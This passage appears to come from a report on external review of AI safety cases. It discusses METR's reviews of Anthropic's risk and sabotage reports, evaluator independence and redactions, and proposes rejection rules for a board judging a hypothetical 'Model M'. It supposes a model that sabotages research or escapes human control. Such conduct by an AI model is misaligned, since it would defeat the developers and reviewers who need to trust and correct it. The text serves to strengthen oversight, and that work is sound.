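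METR had more access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two conclusions need separate arguments, and a board that asked only about present risk would have missed the disagreement about the threshold.

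The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of such access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't check how METR weighed it.

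Two practices from METR's earlier reviews are worth copying. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged separately whether the report gave enough information and whether its analysis was rigorous, and a polished draft can do well on one and badly on the other. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. When Anthropic planned changes, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so later readers can see what the first version got wrong. A reviewer of a resubmitted draft for Model M would need the same information.

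### Access without authority

Anthropic has since given a METR team much closer access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". The team will publish its results. The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

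In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

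METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism, since it has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. But none of the reviewers described here, however willing to criticise, had the power to reject a model, and Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of the reviews. Social ties also cause correlated errors. If the developer and the reviewer learned which risks to worry about from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

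Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard and has to rely on judgement. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that standards can develop. Publication would also help with the problem of shared assumptions, because outsiders with different training are most likely to notice them. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. Both can be right about different files, but a developer that withholds a file should say what kind of evidence it contains, who has seen it and which conclusion depends on it.

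### Rules for the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the assessors' job as accepting or rejecting the developer's case rather than rebuilding it. Assessors may commission independent analyses and write their own statement of reasons. This only works if someone can reject the case, so at least one reviewer should be able to do so without the others' agreement. The developer should not be able to replace that reviewer or cut off their access before the review ends, and the reviewer's pay and future contracts shouldn't depend on the verdict.

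Rejecting a safety argument does not by itself forbid deployment. In established safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The risk owner may have reasons to go ahead after a rejection, but should then sign a separate decision that lists the unresolved doubts, and should not be able to cite the rejected safety case in support.

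Any one of these should block acceptance:

- Someone has raised a defeater that would overturn the conclusion, and nobody has resolved it.
- The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, or covers conditions that nobody tested.
- The argument treats several results as independent without giving a reason.
- The conclusion depends on evidence that no reviewer with the power to reject has seen.

To apply these rules to Model M, reviewers need the full task log, including any excluded runs, the transcripts, the graders' instructions, and the probe's code and threshold. They also need the outside testers' own report, earlier versions of the draft, and every previous review, including those written by models. People outside the company may have to work with less, but they should get a list of what is missing.

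The board would reject the present draft on the first three grounds, and it could do so without believing that M is a saboteur. The developer could return with a smaller request, such as letting M write routine code that people check before anyone uses it. Several months of that work, with a random sample redone independently, would also give the board its first evidence about M from outside the test environment.
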